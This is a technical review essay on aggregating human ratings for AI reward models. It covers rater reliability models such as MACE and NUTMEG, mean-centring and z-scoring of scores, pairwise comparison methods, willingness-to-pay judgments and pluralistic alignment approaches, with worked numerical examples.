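When raters choose labels instead of giving scores, researchers often estimate how reliable each rater is. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026) traces this approach to a 1979 model by Dawid and Skene, which assumes that every item has one hidden true label and that any other label is the rater's error. A later model, MACE, estimates how often each rater deliberately gives the true label and how often they answer without regard to it.

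A simple calculation shows how this can penalize a minority. Suppose a minority group disagrees with the majority on 20% of yes-or-no questions, and the model takes the majority's answers as true. A perfectly careful minority rater then matches the "truth" 80% of the time. Compare a rater who gives the true answer deliberately on a share θ of questions and flips a coin on the rest. The coin is right half the time, so that rater's expected match rate is:

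θ + (1 − θ) / 2

This equals 0.8 when θ is 0.6, so the careful minority rater has the same match rate as someone who guesses on 40% of the questions.

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, change the assumption of a single true label. Their model works as follows:

1. Each group of raters has its own true label for each item. The groups may agree or differ.
2. Each rater has a competence, which is the probability that the rater answers an item properly.
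3. A rater who answers properly gives the true label of their own group. Otherwise, the label comes from the rater's habits, such as always clicking "no".

The researchers give the model each rater's labels and group, and the model jointly estimates each group's true labels and each rater's competence. The careful minority rater now agrees with their own group and gets a high competence score, while a rater who agrees with neither group gets a low one.

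Ivey and colleagues first tested this on simulated raters, whose true opinions they knew. They created 150 raters, about 80% of them in a majority group, and 500 items with two possible labels and five ratings each. They varied how often the groups disagreed and how often raters answered at random. As the groups disagreed on more items, MACE and the four other standard methods became less accurate about the minority's opinions, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. On average, NUTMEG's estimates of the raters' competence had a correlation of 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE.

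The simulation was favourable to NUTMEG because everyone in a group had the same opinion on every item and the model was given each person's group. Even so, NUTMEG tended to overestimate disagreement between groups that almost always agreed and underestimate it between groups that almost always disagreed.

The method also needs more ratings per item when the minority is small. Five ratings per item were enough for 92% accuracy on the minority's opinions when the minority made up 30% of raters, but even 15 were not enough when it made up 10%. If one rater in ten belongs to the minority and each item gets five raters at random, about 59% of items get no minority rater. Many datasets of AI answers have only three to five ratings per answer, so the method could rarely show what a small community thinks of a particular answer.

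The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues reduced ratings of politeness and offensiveness from a 1-to-5 scale to two labels and trained classifiers to predict how each group would respond. For politeness, classifiers trained on NUTMEG's labels came closest to the answers of new raters from each group. For offensiveness, NUTMEG made no significant difference. Ivey and colleagues think the groups did not differ systematically on offensiveness, though individuals disagreed, for example over whether an encouraging remark with a swear word is offensive.

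That result points to the method's main weakness, which is that researchers must choose the groups in advance. Ivey and colleagues ran the model separately for gender, age, race and education, so the same person could count as competent among women but less competent among graduates. Someone who sincerely disagrees with their own group still counts as unreliable, so the group's majority replaces the whole pool's as the norm. Xu and Jurgens caution that group membership doesn't reliably predict individual judgments. They cite research in which moral values influenced people's judgments of offensiveness more than geographic or cultural background did.

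NUTMEG also doesn't separate scale use from preference. If everyone in a group avoids the bottom of the scale out of politeness, the model treats their higher ratings as the group's true opinion. It can, however, separate careless answering from differences that a whole group shares, whatever their cause.

### Grouping raters by how they answer

An alternative is to let the ratings determine the groups. Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, measured how often each pair of raters agreed on the items both had labelled, then grouped raters who tended to agree. In one dataset of Nigerian Pidgin posts, this method sorted the 11 raters into groups of three, three and five. The researchers took a majority vote within each group and trained AI models to predict the groups' labels.

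Grouping raters by how closely their ratings agree requires no personal information about them, and it can find people who think alike but have no demographic traits in common. But a group of strict raters may share an opinion or only a habit of marking low, since either would make their ratings agree.

Belay and colleagues applied the grouping to 15 datasets on sentiment, emotion and hate speech. Training one model per group predicted labels better than training one per rater in 11 of the 15 datasets. It also did better than training a single model on majority labels in 11. However, they combined the groups' predictions by majority vote and scored the result against the majority label. Their results therefore show that modelling groups can help predict what most raters think, but not that minority views have any more influence on the final label.

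Giving each group equal weight would not make the standard neutral, because it would then depend on the number of groups instead of the number of raters. In the ten-rater example, eight raters average 70 and two average 40. If the method found two groups and the developer measured severity from the average of the groups' levels, the reference would be 55. The strict raters would count as 15 points too severe in either version of the pool, so hiring more lenient raters would no longer make the strict ones look worse. But Belay and colleagues set the number of groups in advance and prefer an odd number to avoid ties. If the method had to find three groups and split the lenient raters in two, the reference would be (70 + 70 + 40) / 3 = 60, and the strict raters would count as 20 points too severe.

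### When a common standard is the purpose

Some projects need raters to apply one standard whatever they personally think. If a company bans certain content, whether it takes down a post shouldn't depend on which moderator reads it. A moderator who lets banned posts through is making mistakes, even if they sincerely think the rules are too strict.

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, distinguish these projects from ones that study what people think. They call a project **prescriptive** if it asks raters to apply a belief set out in the guidelines, and **descriptive** if it asks for the raters' own beliefs. They consider both legitimate but argue that researchers should explicitly choose one. Otherwise the data neither show the range of people's beliefs nor consistently reflect any one belief.

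Their experiment shows how much the instructions matter. They randomly divided 60 raters into three groups of 20 and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (short definition) | 72.5% | 0.15 |
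| Does it meet the criteria for hate speech? (detailed guidelines) | 93.7% | 0.78 |

(Fleiss' kappa is similar to Cohen's but works for more than two raters.)

Because the researchers assigned people at random, the groups' personal views of hate speech should have been similar. The detailed guidelines got people to apply the same rules, but there is no reason to think they changed anyone's views. High agreement in such a project is therefore evidence that the guidelines work, not that people share the opinion behind them. The short definition made no difference, which suggests that asking raters to "follow the criteria" achieves little if the criteria leave most decisions to them.

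In a prescriptive project, severity has a definite meaning because raters are judged against written guidelines. If the guidelines settle a case and a rater departs from them, retraining the rater or correcting the score is reasonable. The guidelines may still reflect a majority's view, and Röttger and colleagues warn that guidelines written without marginalized people's involvement can disregard other beliefs. But people can read written guidelines and object to them, which is much harder when the standard is an average that the developer never mentions.

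Calibration may still be worthwhile in a descriptive project, but only with reference questions that don't depend on the opinions under study, such as the earlier question about an answer's length.

Some datasets contain both kinds of rating. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) analyses one of them. Trained experts followed guidelines to label AI-generated images safe or unsafe, while members of the public scored the same kind of material for harm from 0 to 4 by their own perceptions. An expert who labels far fewer images unsafe than the guidelines require needs correcting, but the guidelines are no basis for calling a member of the public too lenient for giving mostly 0s.

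## What normalization does to a learned reward

Scores affect an AI system only through training, and with the usual training method, some differences between raters don't change the result. If the same rater scores every answer to a user's question or request, that rater's harshness doesn't change which answer the system learns to give.

### Why a constant offset cancels

Developers usually train the system to earn high predicted rewards without drifting far from the model they started with. For each prompt, training tries to maximize:

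average reward − β × drift

Drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new model's probabilities for the answers have moved from the starting model's. β sets how heavily drift counts. The solution gives each answer this probability:

new probability = starting probability × e^(reward / β) / Z

Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a strict rater scored all the answers, so every reward is 25 points lower. This multiplies each e^(reward / β) by e^(−25 / β). Z is a sum of the same terms, so it shrinks by the same factor, and the two changes cancel. The same holds for any shift that depends only on the prompt.

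In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a related result. Two reward functions rank all possible models in the same order exactly when one equals the other times a positive constant, plus an amount that can differ from prompt to prompt. The constant has to be the same for every prompt. (With a drift penalty it also affects how far the model moves, since doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β.)

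In PRISM, participants wrote their own prompts and scored all the answers to them, so mean-centring by rater should not change the ideal result of training. In practice it could, because a reward model has to infer why scores are low. If a strict rater asks mostly about health and sees many answers that recommend a doctor, the reward model may learn to associate that advice with low scores and then score it lower for everyone.

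### When different raters score different answers

The offset does not cancel if the answers to a prompt go to different raters. Suppose two raters would score answers X and Y like this:

| Rater | X | Y | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 70 | 75 | 72.5 |
| Strict | 45 | 50 | 47.5 |

A lenient rater and a strict rater both prefer answer Y to answer X by 5 points. Suppose the lenient rater scores only X and the strict rater scores only Y. A reward model trained on the raw scores learns 70 for X and 50 for Y. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 10, the trained system gives X 88% of the time. It would have given X 38% of the time if the reward model had learned the raters' 5-point preference for Y.

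Subtracting each rater's mean turns X's 70 into −2.5 and Y's 50 into +2.5, so Y scores 5 points higher, which is the correct margin. This holds whether the strict rater marks harshly or is actually less satisfied, because both raters prefer Y. Mean-centring may discard a genuine difference in satisfaction here, but that difference shouldn't affect the choice between X and Y.

However, the developer has to estimate these levels from the raters' scores on other answers, since each rater scored only one of X and Y. Y wins only if the estimated levels differ by more than 20 points. If the strict rater's other answers happened to be good and averaged 55, Y would get −5 and lose to X. Suppose each rater scored 32 other answers, drawn at random from the same pool, and each rater's scores have a standard deviation of 20. The estimated difference then has a standard error of 5 points, and mean-centring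 picks the wrong answer about one time in six.

### A direct test on translation ratings

Google researchers have trained the same model on raw and on z-scored ratings. Their model, MetricX, predicts how people would rate a translation, which is much like a reward model's job. In *MetricX-23*, Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) describe training it on ratings from hundreds of non-experts, who had scored translations from 0 to 100. They then compared its predictions with experts' ratings of other translations:

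| Measure | English–German, raw | English–German, z-scored | Chinese–English, raw | Chinese–English, z-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering translations of the same passage | 60.0% | 59.6% | 51.6% | 51.3% |
| Correlation across all translations | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Ordering translation systems | 83.3% | 81.6% | 89.4% | 85.4% |

Z-scoring helped the model compare translations of different passages. It made almost no difference when the model compared translations of the same passage, which is the closest equivalent to choosing between answers to one prompt. It made the model somewhat worse at ranking whole translation systems.

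Z-scoring the expert ratings lowered six of the eight measures. Juraska and colleagues suggest this may be because there were few experts and each had rated different documents, so z-scoring could have removed real differences between documents. They also note that the tests used raw expert scores, which may have favoured the model trained on raw scores. They settled on training first with z-scored non-expert ratings, then with raw expert ratings. A later version, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (2025), uses z-scored non-expert ratings in the first stage of training and raw non-expert ratings, rescaled to match the experts' scale, in the second.

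This is useful evidence about prediction, but it can't show whether z-scoring removed genuine differences in preference. The experts' ratings served as the truth, so if a non-expert was really less satisfied, that counted as error. This makes some sense for translation. But *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025), which compares the two kinds of model, points out that a reward model has to reflect the preferences of its intended audience, which can be extremely broad.

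### Where training loses a genuine difference

Dividing by the spread changes how strongly training favors the higher-scored answer to each prompt. Suppose one rater scores two answers to a prompt 80 and 78, and another rater scores two answers to a different prompt 60 and 10. If the starting model gives each answer half the time and β is 10, training on raw scores leads the system to give the higher-scored answer 55% of the time for the first prompt and 99.3% for the second. After z-scoring, both pairs become +1 and −1. With β lowered to 1 to suit the smaller numbers, the system gives the higher-scored answer 88% of the time for both prompts.

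The second rater would then get the worse answer 12% of the time instead of 0.7%, which is bad unless that rater just uses more of the scale.

Absolute cut-offs depend on the level of the scores. Suppose a system answers only if the predicted score is at least 60 and otherwise refers the user to a person. If a strict rater gives the best available answer 45, the system refers the user. The referral is right if the answer is poor but unnecessary if the rater is harsh. On mean-centred scores, no number means "safe enough", because 0 is only each rater's average score for the answers they saw. The percentiles that *ReasonEdit* uses have the same limitation.

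A developer can sometimes avoid the cut-off by having raters score the referral as one of the possible answers. The rater's offset then applies to the referral as well and cancels.

**Thumbs-up data** depend on a cut-off that each rater chooses. Suppose the two raters who preferred Y give a thumbs-up to anything they would score 60 or higher. The lenient rater gives both answers a thumbs-up and the strict rater gives both a thumbs-down, so neither record shows the preference for Y. Subtracting each rater's average turns all four ratings into 0, which removes the only difference the data recorded, the one between the two raters' approval.

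Protecting the worst-off group requires comparing levels across groups, which centring prevents. Centring sets each group's average to 0, so a group that gets poor answers to all its questions looks no worse off than any other.

Excluding a rater loses even more than these adjustments do. *ReasonEdit* had raters score written critiques of image edits, and dropped one person for "severe structural bias" in scoring before combining the scores. Mean-centring would at least have kept that person's preferences among the critiques.

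### Why comparisons are a hidden normalization

Asking raters only which of two answers is better doesn't record how high or low each rater tends to score, so nobody can later choose to keep that information. It also doesn't record how strongly a rater prefers one answer, so that has to be inferred during training.

The usual method is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

probability of choosing the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−gap))

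where the gap is the first answer's reward minus the second's. The more reliably people choose an answer, the larger its estimated advantage.

But reliable choices don't have to reflect strong preferences. Suppose two raters care equally about a small improvement. One pays attention and picks the better answer 99% of the time, and the other is distracted and picks it 73% of the time. The model estimates gaps of 4.6 and 1.0, as if the attentive rater cared more than four times as much. Whitfill and Slocum give an example of the opposite problem. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and accurate medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model would give both improvements about the same value.

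Researchers then have to choose a scale for the learned rewards. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), which trained game-playing systems on people's comparisons of short clips, calls the reward model's scale "arbitrary". It regularly reset the rewards to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, a value chosen because it made training stable. With a single reward model and one multiplier, this doesn't change the ranking of models. When researchers normalize each rater's rewards separately, they are also making a judgment about how the raters differ.

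Pooling comparisons from many people also limits how much a strong preference can count. *The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) gives an example with two options. For 70% of people, the first option is better by 1 unit. For the other 30%, it is worse by some larger amount, say 10 units. The first option's average utility relative to the second is then 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 10 = −2.3, so a utilitarian would reject it. But the majority choose it 73% of the time and the minority almost never do, so it gets about 51% of all choices. Standard training therefore gives it the higher reward, and would still do so if the minority's loss were 1,000 units.

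Aouad and colleagues also derive a formula for how much each person's preferences influence the pooled reward, assuming that the differences between answers follow a bell curve. The formula implies that a person's influence levels off as their preferences get stronger, which is milder than the paper's conclusion that training ignores the people who care most. Someone whose preferences are ten times stronger than those of a person with mild preferences has about twice the influence, and someone whose preferences are a hundred times stronger has barely more than that. This is close to giving each person one vote, so it resembles z-scoring more than adding up raw scores.

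*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that, if a person's utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features, standard training on pooled comparisons has the same expected effect on everyone's welfare as picking a random rater for each prompt and following that rater's choice. People may find this rule fair for the same reasons they may find equal votes fair. But a developer who collects comparisons to avoid the problems of rating scales adopts it, perhaps without meaning to.

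### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum argue that developers should ask how much better one answer is than another, and they prove that comparisons alone cannot always identify the best model. Suppose model A corrects a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while model B has slightly better wording on two others. Comparisons favour B by two to one. Someone who cares mostly about the medical error and someone who cares mostly about wording would make the same comparisons but want different models. Any method that uses only the comparisons must pick the same model for both people, so it picks the wrong model for one of them.

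Training often makes such trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 test prompts through a standard training run on comparisons, and the model's loss (a measure of how badly it fits people's choices) was higher at the end than at the start on 27 of them.

They propose asking raters the most they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one. They collected over 25,000 such judgments from five raters, who did not have to pay. The raters said naming an amount made each judgment take about 6% to 10% longer. Training then fits the reward model so that the gap between its scores for the two answers matches the amount.

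In one experiment, raters compared pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so they could say which model they preferred overall. Training on the amounts picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on comparisons. This is good evidence that the amounts carry information about how strongly a person feels. But the experiment doesn't test whether amounts are comparable between people, because each rater's amounts only had to predict that rater's choice of model.

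The evidence from a full training run, which combined all the raters, is weaker:

| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the preferred answer | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Same, weighted by the amount offered | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| Same, where the difference is one of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Same, where the difference is one of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |

The model trained on amounts seems to have lost some accuracy on style and gained accuracy on more important differences, as intended. But both models' overall accuracy was close to chance.

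One objection is that an extra dollar is worth more to a poorer rater. Suppose correcting an error would help two raters equally, but the richer one offers $10 and the poorer one $1. With raw amounts, the richer rater's preference counts ten times as much. Whitfill and Slocum rule out this problem by assuming that an extra dollar is worth the same however much money a person has. Robbins's argument that nobody can observe whether two people get the same satisfaction from the same income applies here too.

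They also divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This would correct for income if the poorer rater's offers were all smaller in the same proportion. But a rater may also make small offers because the answers make little difference to them, and dividing by the standard deviation would exaggerate these mild preferences. They justify the step with their theorem that multiplying rewards by a constant changes nothing. But the theorem applies to a single constant for all prompts, and this step uses five constants, one per rater. Each pair of answers in the training data had only one rater, so prompts that went to a rater who made small offers gain weight relative to the others.

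Normalization is easier to defend given the stated aim of learning a single developer's preferences. If raters are trying to report what the developer wants, differences in the spread of their ratings probably reflect how they use the scale. If the aim is to learn what different people want, those differences may instead reflect genuine differences in preference.

For some of the data, Whitfill and Slocum set the value of one reference improvement at 1 and asked raters to value others relative to it rather than in money. This works like a calibration question for spread and has the same weakness, since raters may disagree about how much the reference improvement matters.

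None of these amounts show level, because a rater who finds both answers useless might still pay a little for the better one. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a newer dataset, comes closer. Two years after the original study, 530 of PRISM's participants returned to talk to four AI models. They rated each conversation from 0 to 100, ranked the models and gave the most they would hypothetically pay for a weekly subscription. This amount reflects how much someone values having the model at all, so a participant who gives low ratings but would pay a lot may be a harsh marker. Low ratings with low offers would be harder to interpret, because the participant could be dissatisfied or short of money.

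### Pluralistic methods and what they compare

Pluralistic alignment means training AI systems to represent differing values instead of averaging them away. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) illustrates why a single reward falls short with a case where 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Always giving the majority's answer leaves 49% of people unhappy all the time, while giving each answer in proportion to its support leaves everyone unhappy about half the time.

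The alternatives differ in what they assume about comparing people:

| Method | What must be comparable between people | Can a hidden difference in level change the result? |
|---|---|---|
| A reward per group, highest total | The value of a point | No |
| A reward per group, worst-off first | Levels | Yes |
| A set of rewards that matches vote shares | Nothing | No |
| Sign estimator | The value of a point | No |
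| A reward per person, used only for that person | Nothing | No |

A "no" in the last column means that harsh marking doesn't affect the method's results, but also that the results can't reflect the views of someone who is dissatisfied with everything.

**Separate rewards for groups.** Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, learn a reward for each group from its own comparisons and then apply an explicit rule for combining them. They consider the highest total, the highest product and the highest reward for the worst-off group. In their example, half the population prefers answer P to Q and Q to R, and the other half has the reverse order:

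| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Group 1, if more satisfied with everything | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Pooled comparisons are tied for every pair of answers, so a single reward model can't find the compromise, Q. With separate rewards, Q has the highest product and is best for the worst-off group. (The totals are tied.)

This result depends on both groups having rewards from 0 to 1, which comparisons can't establish. The last row of the table adds 1 to all of group 1's rewards. Group 1 would make the same comparisons, but the worst-off rule and the product rule would now choose R, because group 1 is content with any answer and group 2 is not. Keeping the groups' data separate preserves what each group prefers but not how well off it is, so someone still has to set the reward levels.

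Wojtowicz and colleagues set each person's scale by counting their welfare as 0 when the system chooses at random between two answers. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their choices between AI answers, then simulated several ways of combining them. Both standard training and maximizing total welfare left some people worse off than random choice would have. Adding a floor on each person's welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare somewhat.

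A floor of exactly 0 has the advantage that multiplying someone's utilities by a positive number never moves them across it. The method can therefore identify who falls below the floor without measuring how strongly people feel. But random choice is a low standard for someone whose options are all poor. If every answer to rater B's questions is bad, a system that picks the least bad one still puts B above the floor.

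Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train several reward models instead of one and give each a weight. If 70% of people prefer one answer to another, reward models with 70% of the total weight should score that answer higher. The developer can then use each reward model to train a separate version of the AI system, and can show users several answers, let them pick a version, or choose a version at random according to the weights.

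This method uses only the order in which each reward model ranks the answers, so a rater's level and spread do not affect the result. Halpern and colleagues prove that a small set of reward models is enough, because the number needed grows only in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the average squared difference allowed between the vote shares and the models' shares. In their experiments, the sets matched the votes more closely than the best possible single reward could.

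Vote shares don't show who holds which views, however. If two unrelated questions each split people evenly, the same two groups may form both times, or the groups may differ. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many populations would produce the same shares. They also show that developers can remove the reward models that differ most from the population while still matching the votes fairly well. They offer this as protection against extreme views, but a small community with unusual preferences could also look like an outlier.

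The **sign estimator** of Aouad and colleagues keeps a single reward but trains it differently. It counts only whether the reward model ranks two answers in the order people chose, regardless of how confident the prediction was. This recovers the order of average utilities if people's differences from the average are symmetric, meaning that for each person who likes an answer more than average by some amount, another likes it less by the same amount.

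The method also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, so that utilities inferred from them share a unit. That assumption fails if one rater is attentive and another is distracted, even if they care equally. The symmetry assumption fails in the example where 70% of people gain 1 unit and 30% lose 10. The first option still gets 51% of the choices, so the sign estimator would make the same mistake as standard training.

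Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on 200 simulated people, created by giving an AI model summaries of real people's survey answers. Standard training ranked about 12% of pairs differently from the simulated population's average preference, compared with about 8% for the sign estimator. The improvement held even though these preferences were not symmetric. But the researchers worked out each simulated person's utilities from choice probabilities, which assumes that consistency measures strength of preference, so the test could not check that assumption.

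If each user gets answers trained on their own reward, the system doesn't need to compare people. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) learned a separate reward for each of eight people from their ratings of a simulated agent's behaviour. These rewards worked almost as well as ones learned from simulated ratings, although people often gave different ratings to behaviour that scored about the same on the task.

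Personal rewards usually share one underlying model, so differences in scale become a problem again. In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) infer a user's preferences from a few of that user's comparisons. They found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different users, which made it harder to train one system for all of them. They replaced each reward with the probability that the user would prefer that option to the others in the data. This puts every user's rewards between 0 and 1, much as percentiles do, and it improved performance in simulated control tasks. It also gives a user who cares a great deal and one who barely cares similar influence over the shared system.

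Their method predicted preferences between AI answers with 75% accuracy for two kinds of simulated user, one who valued helpfulness and one who valued honesty. A standard reward model was 50% accurate. That gap overstates the likely benefit for real people, because the researchers had removed the pairs on which both kinds of user agreed, and a single reward can't do well on the remaining pairs.

PRISM-X tested personalization with real people, and the gains were much smaller. Kirk and colleagues compared a model fine-tuned on each participant's earlier feedback with one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled feedback. Without knowing which model was which, participants preferred both fine-tuned models to an unadapted model and to one that was only given a description of the participant. But the personalized model was only marginally better than the pooled one. They suggest that pooled training may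 already capture some personal preferences, because people who want different things also tend to ask about different things.

The comparison doesn't show whether keeping participants' levels would have helped. PRISM recorded scores from 1 to 100, but both fine-tuning methods used only which answer each participant preferred, so the levels were gone before training.
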